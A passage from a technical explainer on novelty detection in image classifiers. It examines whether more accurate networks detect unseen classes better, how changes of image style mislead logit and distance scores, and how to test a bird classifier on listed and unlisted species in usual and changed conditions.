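Over the first four rows, AUROC rises by about half a point for each point of accuracy. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1, raises AUROC by 4.6 points but accuracy by only 1.7. It therefore probably helps detection in some way that accuracy doesn't measure.

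### What pooling can hide

The correlation of 0.95 combines datasets of very different difficulty. Digits are easy to classify and novel digits are easy to detect, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. These differences in difficulty alone can produce a high correlation, as an invented example shows.

| Dataset | Version A, accuracy / AUROC | Version B, accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98 / 97 | 99 / 96 |
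| Small photographs | 90 / 90 | 91 / 89 |
| Varied objects | 70 / 71 | 71 / 70 |

The correlation over all six pairs is above 0.99, even though version B is more accurate and worse at detecting novel classes on every dataset. Someone choosing between two classifiers for the same birds would draw the wrong conclusion from the pooled correlation.

In the real results, accuracy and AUROC are correlated even without pooling. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 across training recipes on TinyImageNet alone, and 0.97 for four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. Even with only four points, a correlation that strong in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time if accuracy and AUROC were unrelated. Pooling therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but doesn't account for all of it. The trend may also weaken at very high accuracies, where Vaze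 and colleagues found it less clear, although AUROC was also close to its maximum there, which makes any pattern hard to see.

### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues first explain the trend through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it gives confidence $p$, a share $p$ of its answers is correct:

$$P(\hat y=y\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p .$$

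With unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated classifier minimizes the usual training loss. This gives a reason to expect networks with lower test error to be better calibrated, and therefore less confident about novel classes.

The last step doesn't follow, because calibration is measured only on inputs from the known classes. A classifier that names every listed bird correctly with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even if it also calls every unlisted bunting a sparrow with 100% confidence.

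Misclassified known images lower AUROC, so having fewer of them may explain more of the trend. In the earlier example with invented values for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.4 points of AUROC, close to the half point seen on TinyImageNet. If so, the detector scores novel images as before, and AUROC rises only because fewer known images look strange. A tester can check this by recomputing AUROC with only the correctly classified known images. If the trend disappears, greater accuracy has not made novel classes easier to tell from those images.

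A second explanation from Vaze and colleagues concerns feature length. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length of test features. Known and novel images had features of similar length at first, but the known ones grew much longer during training. Yu and colleagues had explained why training lengthens familiar features, but when a training image confuses the network, shortening its feature lowers the loss. A novel image that looks confusing should therefore get a short feature. Feature length alone was a very good novelty score in this experiment.

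The argument depends on the classifier being uncertain about the novel image. It may not be uncertain about a bunting that closely resembles one sparrow class in the training set and no other training class.

### Distance scores follow accuracy more loosely

Most of these results use MSP or the maximum logit. Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*, instead used the Euclidean distance from a feature to the nearest class mean. They trained ResNets with no regularisation or with one of four techniques: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), label smoothing, Mixup (training on blends of two images) and CutMix (pasting part of one image into another). The table gives accuracy and AUROC, averaged over three runs.

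| Training | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 novel | TinyImageNet, 100 known and 100 novel | Aircraft, 35 known and 35 novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 93.0 / 65 | 62.7 / 53 | 79.4 / 65 |
| Weight decay | 94.8 / 88 | 65.5 / 69 | 80.7 / 66 |
| Label smoothing | 93.2 / 80 | 62.1 / 68 | 79.1 / 57 |
| Mixup | 95.3 / 83 | 66.8 / 63 | 80.8 / 68 |
| CutMix | 95.3 / 89 | 67.5 / 69 | 76.4 / 61 |

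On TinyImageNet, label smoothing made the network slightly less accurate but raised AUROC by 15 points. Mixup produced a more accurate network than weight decay but a worse detector. Within each of the five tests that Rabin and colleagues ran, the five average accuracies correlate positively with the five average AUROCs, with coefficients from 0.40 on TinyImageNet to 0.85 on a six-class version of CIFAR-10.

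Those correlations are rough. Each is calculated from only five data points, and for TinyImageNet and aircraft, every run used a new random choice of known classes, so differences of a few AUROC points may be due to which classes were chosen. The largest gains are also measured from networks with no regularisation, which hardly anyone would use. Among the four regularised networks on CIFAR-10, AUROC still varies by 9 points while accuracy varies by 2.

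On CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced the average cosine between class means from 0.58 to 0.21, and the average cosine between novel features and class means from 0.56 to 0.27. These measurements suggest that spreading the classes apart left more empty space for novel images to fall into. On aircraft, the average cosine between class means barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.77, and AUROC fell. If known aircraft families remain crowded together, a distance score can't easily distinguish a new family from them.

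When Ren and colleagues trained a classifier longer on genetic sequences, its accuracy rose, but the plain Mahalanobis score got worse at detecting novel classes. The relative Mahalanobis score improved along with accuracy, so whether a more accurate classifier detected novel classes better depended on the score.

Distance scores are less closely linked to classifier accuracy, but that doesn't make them worse overall. On four small open-set tests in *TriScore* (2026), the nearest-neighbour score averaged 84.9% and GEN, a logit score, averaged 84.7%.

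### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that logit scores can detect novel classes because they respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

Suppose the sparrow logit adds up the outputs of four learned detectors, for a streaked breast, a brown crown, a stubby bill and a notched tail. A clear photograph of a listed sparrow activates all four and scores 4. If a branch hides the tail, the sparrow scores 3. An unlisted bunting with the same breast, crown and tail but a thicker bill also scores 3, so by this measure it is as familiar as the half-hidden sparrow. If the bunting also has a white wing patch that no listed bird has, the network may have no detector for it, in which case the score stays at 3. An owl activates almost none of the four and scores close to 0.

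This would explain why accuracy helps, but only to a limited extent. A network that separates more listed species has to learn more detectors, so a novel bird can fail to activate more of them. A close relative of a listed species still activates most of them, and even perfect accuracy doesn't help if the relative differs only in a detail the network never needed to learn.

If the hypothesis is right, detection should also fail when a photograph contains both a novel object and a familiar one, because the familiar object activates the feature detectors for it as usual. The earlier photograph of a flying fox in front of oranges fits this prediction, since it misled only the network that recognised the oranges. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a similar problem, in which classifiers tend to mistake novel classes for very similar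 training classes with high confidence.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, examined the strongest activation in each block of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images from the six withheld classes produced activations similar to those for known images in early blocks and differed only in later ones. Images of house numbers differed in the early blocks and were more like known images in the later ones. The result for the withheld classes fits the explanation that novel classes share simple patterns with the known ones but lack the class-specific features that come later, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

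Missing features should also make the whole feature vector shorter, but the evidence for this is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained an extra layer to project features into two dimensions, and novel images had shorter projections than known ones for both CIFAR-10 and birds. But *PostMax*, a newer score, divides the maximum logit by the feature's length because novel images can have longer features than known ones in large-scale models. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the maximum logit with and without this division on networks trained in four ways. On the hard aircraft split, dividing by length lowered AUROC every time, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. On the hard bird split, it changed AUROC by at most 0.3 points. Length therefore helps somewhat in detecting novel aircraft but hardly at all in detecting the most difficult novel birds.

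The hypothesis concerns logit scores, and distance scores can detect slightly more. A bird with a sparrow's breast and a warbler's wing may activate many of the feature detectors learned in training, but in a combination that lies far from every class mean. However, a distance score can't detect the white wing patch either if the patch doesn't change the feature vector.

### Scores on close relatives

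The Semantic Shift Benchmark tests how well accurate classifiers detect novel classes that are closely related to the training classes. Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 bird species to an accuracy of 86.2%. The maximum logit detected the easy novel species with an AUROC of 88.3% and the hard ones with 79.3%. For aircraft, the AUROCs were 90.7% and 82.3%. For ImageNet, where accuracy was 78.8%, they were 78.7% and 72.8%. ARPL did worse on birds (83.5% for easy species and 75.5% for hard ones) and slightly better on ImageNet (79.3% and 74.0%).

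The two bird results differ by 9 points even though they come from the same network and so share one accuracy figure. The car results show more clearly that a classifier can make almost no mistakes on known cars and still often accept a different model year. The car classifier was 97.1% accurate, and when Wang and colleagues ran the same benchmark with a ResNet-50, the maximum logit scored 94.0% on easy cars but only 82.2% on hard ones.

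Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and energy because both use feature length. On four small open-set tests, the maximum logit averaged 90.3% and MSP 88.9%. On the hard splits for birds and ImageNet, however, these two scores differ by no more than 0.1 points, so the advantage doesn't extend to the novel classes that most resemble the training classes.

Their comparison of training methods also complicates the accuracy trend. The table shows the maximum logit for CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over six OOD datasets that are mostly far from CIFAR-10. Outlier Exposure trains the network to be uncertain about a large set of extra images.

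| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| ARPL with synthetic examples | 91.0% | 95.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.2% | 98.6% |

The most accurate of the three networks is the worst detector. Outlier Exposure depends on extra images that resemble the novel images. On the hard bird split, it lowered AUROC from 79.3% to 73.8% with one set of extra images and to 70.3% with another.

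Wang and colleagues state that detection improves with accuracy on small datasets and worsens with it on large ones. Their accompanying plot gives this little support because it compares OOD detection with open-set recognition, not with accuracy. But in the results of Vaze and colleagues on ImageNet, a large dataset, detection improves with accuracy, at least for ordinary training.

The October 2026 tables in *SmoothOperator* give a more recent test. Bahavan and colleagues compare methods that arrange features on a sphere, with each class compact and far from the others. They add SmoothOP, which adjusts label smoothing for each image according to how clearly its class stands out. Each cell gives accuracy, then the maximum logit's AUROC on easy and hard novel classes.

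| Training method | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCON | 71.7; 79.2 / 68.7 | 81.2; 82.2 / 75.4 | 90.9; 89.3 / 79.1 |
| SpHOR-Lite | 74.2; 79.9 / 69.4 | 83.5; 77.4 / 74.0 | 91.8; 88.5 / 78.3 |
| ConOSR | 75.9; 81.0 / 69.9 | 85.7; 85.7 / 77.6 | 92.7; 89.8 / 80.9 |
| SpHOR | 77.1; 82.2 / 70.9 | 85.8; 85.9 / 76.9 | 92.9; 90.4 / 81.2 |
| SpHOR with SmoothOP | 77.3; 83.0 / 71.5 | 85.9; 86.1 / 77.1 | 93.3; 91.0 / 81.3 |

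The smaller images seem to be the main reason these scores are lower than the 2021 ones. Bahavan and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide, while Vaze and colleagues used images 448 pixels wide, which preserve more of the fine detail on a bird's bill or wing. SmoothOP adds less than a point to SpHOR in each AUROC column, and many of those gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

On birds, AUROC rises with accuracy. On aircraft, SpHOR-Lite is 2.3 points more accurate than SupCON, but its AUROC is 4.8 points lower on easy novel classes and 1.4 points lower on hard ones. The same reversal appears on cars.

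The *SmoothOperator* tables also include NNGuide, which combines energy with similarity to training features. Its results can be used to partly check whether feature-based scores follow accuracy to the same extent. The correlations between accuracy and AUROC on the hard splits, across the four methods without SmoothOP, are as follows.

| Score | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
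| NNGuide | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Each correlation comes from four networks, so the differences between them mean little. All six are positive, so both scores generally improve with accuracy, but neither does so reliably on every dataset. NNGuide has a lower AUROC than the maximum logit in 11 of the 12 comparisons on hard splits, by as much as 6.8 points on birds. Adding information about neighbouring features therefore usually made close relatives harder to detect.

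### Stronger encoders and confident mistakes

Replacing the encoder, the part of the network that produces the features, can also improve a classifier. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, argue that a stronger encoder can make confident mistakes more common. They measure the share of novel images accepted by the detector, counting only images to which the classifier gives at least 90% confidence. On aircraft, replacing a ResNet-50 with DINOv2 raised this share from 48% to 87% with MSP, and from 93% to 98% with energy. The share of known images that the system accepted and named correctly also rose, from 10% to 50% with MSP.

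The comparison uses each system's default threshold, so the encoder isn't the only difference between them. A system that accepts and correctly names only 10% of known aircraft either rejects most of them or misnames most of them. In a later comparison, Chen and colleagues moved the MSP threshold for the DINOv2 system so that it rejected 70% of known aircraft instead of 48%. The share of confident novel images it accepted fell from 87% to 33%. That change is larger than the one they attribute to the encoder. To show that the stronger encoder is at fault, they would need to compare the two systems when both reject the same share of known images.

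DINOv2 was also the less accurate classifier on aircraft. Chen and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on its frozen features. Their results imply an accuracy of at most 78%, and the maximum logit had an AUROC of 56.5% over all the novel aircraft. The fully trained ResNet-50 of Vaze and colleagues was at least 87% accurate, and its easy and hard AUROCs average 85.7% when weighted by the number of images. On birds, the DINOv2 classifier was at least 90% accurate, compared with 86% for the ResNet-50, but its AUROC was only slightly higher (83.6% against 82.1%). Both comparisons fit a loose positive link between accuracy and detection, though the networks differ in several other ways.

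The same experiments are better evidence about the choice of score, because every score in the next table uses the same DINOv2 features and linear classifier. The first number in each cell is AUROC. The second is the share of confident novel images that each score accepts when all the scores reject the same share of known images (41% for birds, 70% for aircraft and 24% for ImageNet).

| Score | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet, hard |
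|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2 / 26% | 64.8 / 33% | 84.6 / 85% |
| Maximum logit | 83.6 / 33% | 56.5 / 47% | 89.9 / 45% |
| ViM | 82.6 / 25% | 65.3 / 10% | 91.8 / 36% |
| NCI | 44.4 / 73% | 55.1 / 35% | 38.7 / 87% |

On aircraft, ViM has nearly the same AUROC as MSP but accepts far fewer of the images that the classifier gets confidently wrong. ViM can do this because its residual uses parts of the feature that don't affect the logits. The test is somewhat unfair to MSP because it selects images by high confidence, which is what MSP measures. The 70% rejection rate for known aircraft is also far too high for most uses.

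NCI falls below 50% on birds and ImageNet. It relies on neural collapse, which is unlikely here because nobody trained these DINOv2 features on the known classes. The linear classifier is still accurate on birds, which is another reason not to infer from accuracy that a particular geometric score will work.

### Using accuracy in place of a direct test

Accuracy is most useful for comparing versions of one network that differ only in things like depth, image size or length of training. If one version of a bird classifier is five points more accurate than another, it will probably also be better at detecting species it wasn't trained on when both use the same logit score, so the owner can test it first. Accuracy is a weaker guide with a distance score, and a change in the loss, label smoothing or encoder can make the less accurate version the better detector.

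Accuracy poorly predicts the detection rate itself. On TinyImageNet, each additional point of accuracy corresponded to about half a point of AUROC. If the same rate applied to the bird classifier of Vaze and colleagues, raising its accuracy from 86.2% to 100% would raise AUROC on the hard species from 79.3% to about 86%. This is a crude extrapolation from a different dataset, but it suggests that a classifier that perfectly identified the training species would still miss many unfamiliar ones.

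Before relying on accuracy, an owner can test whether detection improves with it on the species set aside for tuning. The owner trains several versions of the classifier, computes AUROC separately for each of those species with the score that will be in use, and checks whether the more accurate versions do better on the closest relatives of the training species. If AUROC rises with accuracy for owls but stays level for buntings, further gains in accuracy are unlikely to improve the detection of buntings.

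A classifier's errors on listed birds may be more useful than its overall accuracy. If it often confuses two listed sparrows, it seems to represent their differences poorly, so it is worth testing early on an unlisted sparrow. Telling the two apart well is weaker evidence that it will detect an unlisted sparrow, because the details that separate them may not be the ones that distinguish a third species.

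## When image style changes but the class does not

A detector that accepts an unlisted bunting may also reject a listed sparrow shown in a pencil drawing or a blurred photograph. The classifier may still label the sparrow correctly, but the unusual style moves the image's features away from those of the training photographs, sometimes further than a change of species would. In those cases, a threshold strict enough to reject the bunting also rejects the sparrow.

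The Mahalanobis distance is prone to this because it adds up small shifts in every direction. Suppose the features are rescaled to have variance 1 in each of $D$ directions. A novel class in the usual style shifts the mean by a vector of length $d$, and a new style shifts the mean of a known class by a vector of length $s$. The approximation used earlier for dilution then gives

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2-s^2}{\sqrt{4D+4d^2+4s^2}}\right).$$

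As before, 512 dimensions and $d^2=76$ give an AUROC of 94% when the known classes appear in ordinary photographs. Now suppose they appear as sketches, which shifts every coordinate by just over half a standard deviation, so that $s^2=150$. No single coordinate looks odd, but AUROC drops to 9%, so a sketch of a known class looks less familiar than an image of the novel class about 91% of the time.

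### New classes or mistakes

Whether a detector is wrong to reject the drawing depends on its purpose. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, distinguish two goals. In new-class detection, the detector should reject only species outside the training classes, so it should accept a sparrow from a training class however it is drawn. In failure detection, it should accept images the classifier labels correctly and reject those it mislabels. The mislabeled images include every bird from outside the training classes, as well as any sparrow from a training class that the classifier calls a finch.

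Someone collecting photographs of unlisted species to extend the classifier needs new-class detection, but an app that shows users a species name needs failure detection, because it has to catch wrong names whatever their cause.

Researchers still disagree about whether detectors should flag known classes when the image style changes. *COOkeD* (2025) counts known classes in a new style as in-distribution because the classifier ought to recognise them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known classes as shifts to detect, and *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) does the same for images with ink annotations. Li and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a model that copes with noisy images or scans from another hospital than one that flags them.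 They also found that Outlier Exposure, which trains on extra unfamiliar images, often makes classifiers less accurate on known classes under such changes.

### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues wanted to measure how detectors respond to new classes separately from how they respond to style, so they needed images of new classes that look like ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes. The images come from the full ImageNet database, whose makers collected them in the same way as the images of the 1,000 known classes.

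Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort removing ambiguous classes. They first dropped the known classes and their broader and narrower terms, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also dropped everything that WordNet lists under "organism", because WordNet sorts living things both by biology and by everyday categories. For example, "herbivore" contains photographs of cattle but is neither above nor below "cattle" in the tree.

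It can also be unclear whether a class is unfamiliar, because that depends on what the classifier has learned. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar animal in an unusual form. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each known class with a broader term that still separates it from the other known classes, and excluded candidate unfamiliar classes that fell under those terms.

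After the WordNet removals, 5,074 classes were left to check against the 1,000 known ones. The team compared only classes with the same direct parent, such as "coffee maker" and "microwave", which cut the number of comparisons from more than five million to 13,831. They excluded classes that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as violins and violas. Choosing the classes took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled images took another six.

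Because the search started from siblings of known classes, many of the novel classes are close relatives by the smallest-distance measure. But the final list has no animals, so the results apply to birds only by analogy.

### Known classes as sketches

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Images of new classes always came from ImageNet-OOD, while images of known classes were ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), artistic renditions such as cartoons and origami (ImageNet-R), or sketches (ImageNet-Sketch). The table gives the average AUROC for six of the scores, first for new-class detection and then for failure detection.

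| Score | Ordinary | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 / 86.9 | 55.5 / 80.8 | 48.0 / 76.1 | 46.4 / 76.8 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 / 84.1 | 52.3 / 76.9 | 40.4 / 68.9 | 41.0 / 72.6 |
| Energy | 79.9 / 83.1 | 51.5 / 75.5 | 38.9 / 66.4 | 39.9 / 70.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 / 82.5 | 46.4 / 70.7 | 35.9 / 67.1 | 31.8 / 64.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 / 65.9 | 43.6 / 57.1 | 37.8 / 58.4 | 30.7 / 51.0 |
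| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 / 55.0 | 39.7 / 51.9 | 36.9 / 52.7 | 26.3 / 47.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the two distance scores are much worse than MSP at detecting new classes. On sketches, the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 30.7%, meaning it ranks a random photograph of a new class as more familiar than a random sketch of a known class about 69% of the time. On both sketches and renditions, every score, including MSP, is worse than chance.

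The Mahalanobis score drops 34 points from ordinary photographs to sketches, and MSP drops 33. By this measure, the Mahalanobis score is only slightly more sensitive to style, and it does worse than MSP on sketches mainly because it was already behind on photographs. ViM is better evidence that feature geometry adds to the problem, because it ties with MSP on ordinary photographs but scores almost 15 points lower on sketches.

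The same difference appears when the threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD. MSP then discards 18% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier names correctly, and ViM discards 22%. Of the corrupted photographs that the classifier still names correctly, MSP discards 54% and ViM discards 85%. The Mahalanobis score discards 92% of these corrupted photographs, but also 59% of the ordinary ones.

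In failure detection, MSP is the best of the nine scores in every column. The maximum logit beats it by 0.7 points at detecting new classes among ordinary photographs but loses by 2.8 points at detecting failures. Yang and colleagues traced this to known images that the classifier gets wrong. When they compared those images with novel ones, AUROC was 54.7% for MSP and 61.8% for the maximum logit. When they compared correctly classified images with novel ones, it was 86.9% and 86.3%. The maximum logit therefore gains by scoring the classifier's mistakes as more familiar, which helps it detect new classes but makes those mistakes harder to catch.

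### The zoomed ostrich and the untrained networks

The ImageNet-OOD paper includes a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly with almost 100% confidence. ViM scores it as more familiar than 99% of the novel images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed the image, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence, but it now ranked above only 61.6% of the novel images by ViM and 83.7% by energy, compared with 95.3% by MSP. This is a single picture, and zooming can also remove some of the background, but the class and the predicted label stayed the same.

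In a larger experiment, Yang and colleagues compared style and class at matched distances. They divided the artistic renditions and the novel images into 100 groups each by their distance from the closest known photograph, measured with a separate network trained without labels on other images. At similar distances, ViM and energy flagged renditions of known classes more readily than they flagged novel classes. For energy, the fitted AUROC at distance zero was 85% to 87% for renditions and 76% to 78% for novel classes. For MSP, the two ranges overlapped. The size of the gap is approximate because it depends on extrapolating to zero and on the separate network being equally sensitive to style and class.

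Some of this sensitivity exists before training. Yang and colleagues computed the scores on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. The scores tended to mark heavily blurred photographs as unfamiliar, and noisy photographs and artistic renditions as familiar. The scores' AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was close to 50%.

The researchers call this a failed sanity check, since no class is familiar to an untrained network. But a random network still computes something from the pixels, and blur changes the pixels of every image in a similar way. The experiment shows that a score can react to style without any knowledge of classes, but not how much of a trained network's reaction arises this way. The result of about 50% on ImageNet-OOD suggests that the novel photographs match the known ones in style.

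### Why ViM's advantage disappeared

ViM scored 88.9% and MSP 84.6% on OpenImage-O, which draws its photographs from a different collection, but both scored 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the two scores differed most for a ResNet-50. ViM tended to reject images that looked like textures, and OpenImage-O seemed to have many of these. They therefore attribute ViM's advantage largely to differences in how the photographs look, which ImageNet-OOD was designed to minimise.

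The explanation is plausible, but it rests on inspecting a few extreme examples. The classes in OpenImage-O may also be further from the known ones, and ViM usually does better on such classes. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to change the style while keeping the novel classes the same.

In medical images, the effects of style and class can be hard to separate. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) reports that a Mahalanobis detector combining several layers was nearly perfect at detecting cells from another species, photographed at another institution with another scanner. It did much worse when the main difference was a new cell type from the same species. The change of scanner may explain much of the near-perfect result, but the cells in that test were also less similar to the training cells.

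### Full-spectrum evaluation

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposed that tests also include images of known classes in new styles and count them as familiar. Methods that had been nearly perfect on a standard test based on handwritten digits did much worse after this change. On the original test, a score that used only image statistics from an early layer beat all of them, so a detector could solve that test without recognising digits.

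Zhang and colleagues included this kind of evaluation in *OpenOOD v1.5*. For ImageNet, they added about 50,000 style-shifted images to 45,000 ordinary ones. The added images were corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the same classes. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near sets. MSP's AUROC, for example, fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on a ResNet-50.

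The combined figure hides how badly the detector does on the added images. If they make up a share $q$ of the familiar side, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{usual}}+q\,A_{\text{changed}}.$$

With $q=50/95$, MSP's results imply that $A_{\text{changed}}$ is about 47%. This is slightly worse than guessing and close to what Yang and colleagues measured on renditions and sketches.

Classification accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the mixture, which implies about 35% accuracy on the added images. A failure detector should therefore reject around two thirds of them. Full-spectrum evaluation counts each of those rejections as an error, so it tests only new-class detection.

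Training on more varied images helps some scores much more than others. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised MSP's near AUROC by only 2.4 points in this evaluation. It raised the near AUROC of SHE, a score that compares features with a stored pattern for each class, from 61.2% to 69.7%.

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) repeats the comparison on stronger networks. The paper's own detector, OCO, checks whether the objects it finds in an image usually appear together. The table gives AUROC for a DINOv2 transformer, first with ordinary known images and then with the style-shifted ones added.

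| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 64.5 / 49.1 | 77.1 / 61.2 | 81.3 / 67.7 |
| NECO | 64.2 / 48.5 | 77.2 / 61.0 | 81.8 / 68.1 |
| fDBD | 65.5 / 49.5 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 85.2 / 72.2 |
| OCO | 72.1 / 58.3 | 81.3 / 67.5 | 87.8 / 77.4 |

Pretraining on 142 million images didn't prevent the drop, and on SSB-hard the first three scores do about as well as guessing. But the scores based on feature geometry don't decline noticeably more than the maximum logit does. For NECO, this may be partly because its form for transformers includes the largest logit. That explanation doesn't apply to fDBD, which uses distances to the decision boundaries.

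In a related test, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) style-shifted all the known images and left the novel ones ordinary. ViM reached 64.7%, ahead of the maximum logit (61.3%) and energy (59.4%). The paper's own method, which examines the components of an object, reached 79.6%. A change of style therefore harms nearly every detector. It harms feature-geometry scores more than other scores in the 13 convolutional networks, though not in every model.

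### When the novel images change too

Fog blurs images of buntings, an unfamiliar class, as much as images of sparrows, a training class. Standard full-spectrum tests leave this case out because all their images of unfamiliar classes keep their original style.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap with ImageNet-FS-X. The benchmark divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 novel ones, separating close relatives so that, for example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are novel. It divides the corrupted, artistic and newer versions of these classes the same way, so the known and novel groups each contain both ordinary and changed images.

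All nine detectors tested lost between 3.7 and 7.3 percentage points when the changed images were added. MCM, a version of MSP for CLIP, fell from 74.3% to 68.8%, and NegPrompt, the best of the nine, fell from 81.0% to 75.1%. The detectors' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). All nine use CLIP and none is a standard feature-geometry score, so the stable ranking may not extend to the Mahalanobis distance.

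In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested feature-geometry scores, and some failed badly. They applied the same 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to both known and novel images. The table gives average AUROC over five novel sets, with results for clean images first. RegNet is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and Swin-T is a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

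| Score | RegNet, ImageNet | Swin-T, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 / 72.8 | 84.3 / 63.4 |
| Energy | 85.5 / 76.2 | 89.8 / 68.4 |
| ViM | 87.6 / 30.3 | 66.3 / 45.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6 / 26.3 | 41.1 / 33.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0 / 50.7 | 87.7 / 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.5 / 62.0 | 91.5 / 69.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9 / 37.8 | 88.5 / 64.9 |

An AUROC of 26.3% means that corrupted novel images usually look more familiar than corrupted known ones. This can happen if the corruption moves features in roughly the opposite direction to the change of class. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two shifts, the average squared distance of the novel images exceeds that of the known ones by

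$$d^2+2ds\cos\theta .$$

At a right angle, the corruption adds the same amount to both. With the earlier values of $d^2=76$ and $s^2=150$, setting $\cos\theta=-0.5$ makes the difference $-31$ and lowers AUROC to about 29%. Lee and colleagues did not measure this effect, but it could explain the reversal they observed.

The reversal isn't universal. On Swin-T, Mahalanobis++ and, by a small margin, the nearest-neighbour score still beat MSP after corruption. Most of the novel sets for both networks are far from the training classes, such as scenes and textures, so the table can't show how corruption affects the detection of novel classes that resemble the training classes.

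Lee and colleagues used the true labels to draw a line from the average corrupted feature of the novel classes to that of the known classes. Position along this line separated the two groups well, so corruption had made the training statistics a poor reference without erasing the class information.

### The two-by-two test

The owner of a bird classifier can check for all of these problems with four groups of photographs: listed and unlisted species, each in the usual style and in a changed one. The unlisted species should be close relatives of listed ones. The changed style should be one users will encounter, such as fog, dusk or a different camera. Software can apply the same blur to listed and unlisted birds, which makes the groups easy to match, but the owner should also include some real photographs taken in fog.

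The threshold is set using ordinary photographs of listed birds, as it would be in practice. The example uses invented figures for the share of each group that the detector accepts.

| | Usual style | In fog |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sparrows | 95% | 45% |
| Unlisted buntings | 70% | 20% |

Fog lowers acceptance by 50 points for both species, while the change of species, which the detector is supposed to detect, lowers it by only 25 points in either style. Testing only on clear sparrows and foggy buntings would give acceptance rates of 95% and 20% and make the detector look excellent. With 200 photographs in each group, each rate is uncertain by at most about 7 points either way.

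Five AUROC comparisons are also worth computing.

| First group | Second group | What the AUROC measures |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, usual | Unlisted, usual | Detection of new species when style stays fixed |
| Listed, changed | Unlisted, changed | Whether detection survives the new conditions |
| Listed, changed | Unlisted, usual | Whether style outweighs species; below 50% means that it usually does |
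| Listed, usual | Unlisted, changed | Both differences together, which can flatter the detector |
| Listed, usual | Listed, changed | Response to style alone; 50% is ideal for new-class detection |

If the unlisted photographs come from a different source, even the "usual" column may contain a hidden change of style. The owner can check by running the first comparison on several copies of the network with random weights. An AUROC well away from 50% suggests that the two groups differ in simple image statistics. A result near 50% is reassuring but doesn't rule out subtler differences.

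For failure detection, the owner also has to divide the listed birds by whether the classifier names them correctly. Suppose it misnames 40 of 100 photographs of sparrows in fog, and the detector rejects 55, including all 40 of those. All 55 rejections are errors if the detector's job is to find new classes, but only 15 are errors if its job is to find the classifier's mistakes.

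## When novel inputs share a background or other spurious cue

A familiar background can make a novel input look known. Suppose a classifier learns to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and most of its training photographs of waterbirds show open water. The water predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does, so the network can learn to associate water with the waterbird label. A photograph of an empty lake, or of a boat on the water, is then a spurious OOD input, because it contains no bird but much of what the network uses to recognise waterbirds.

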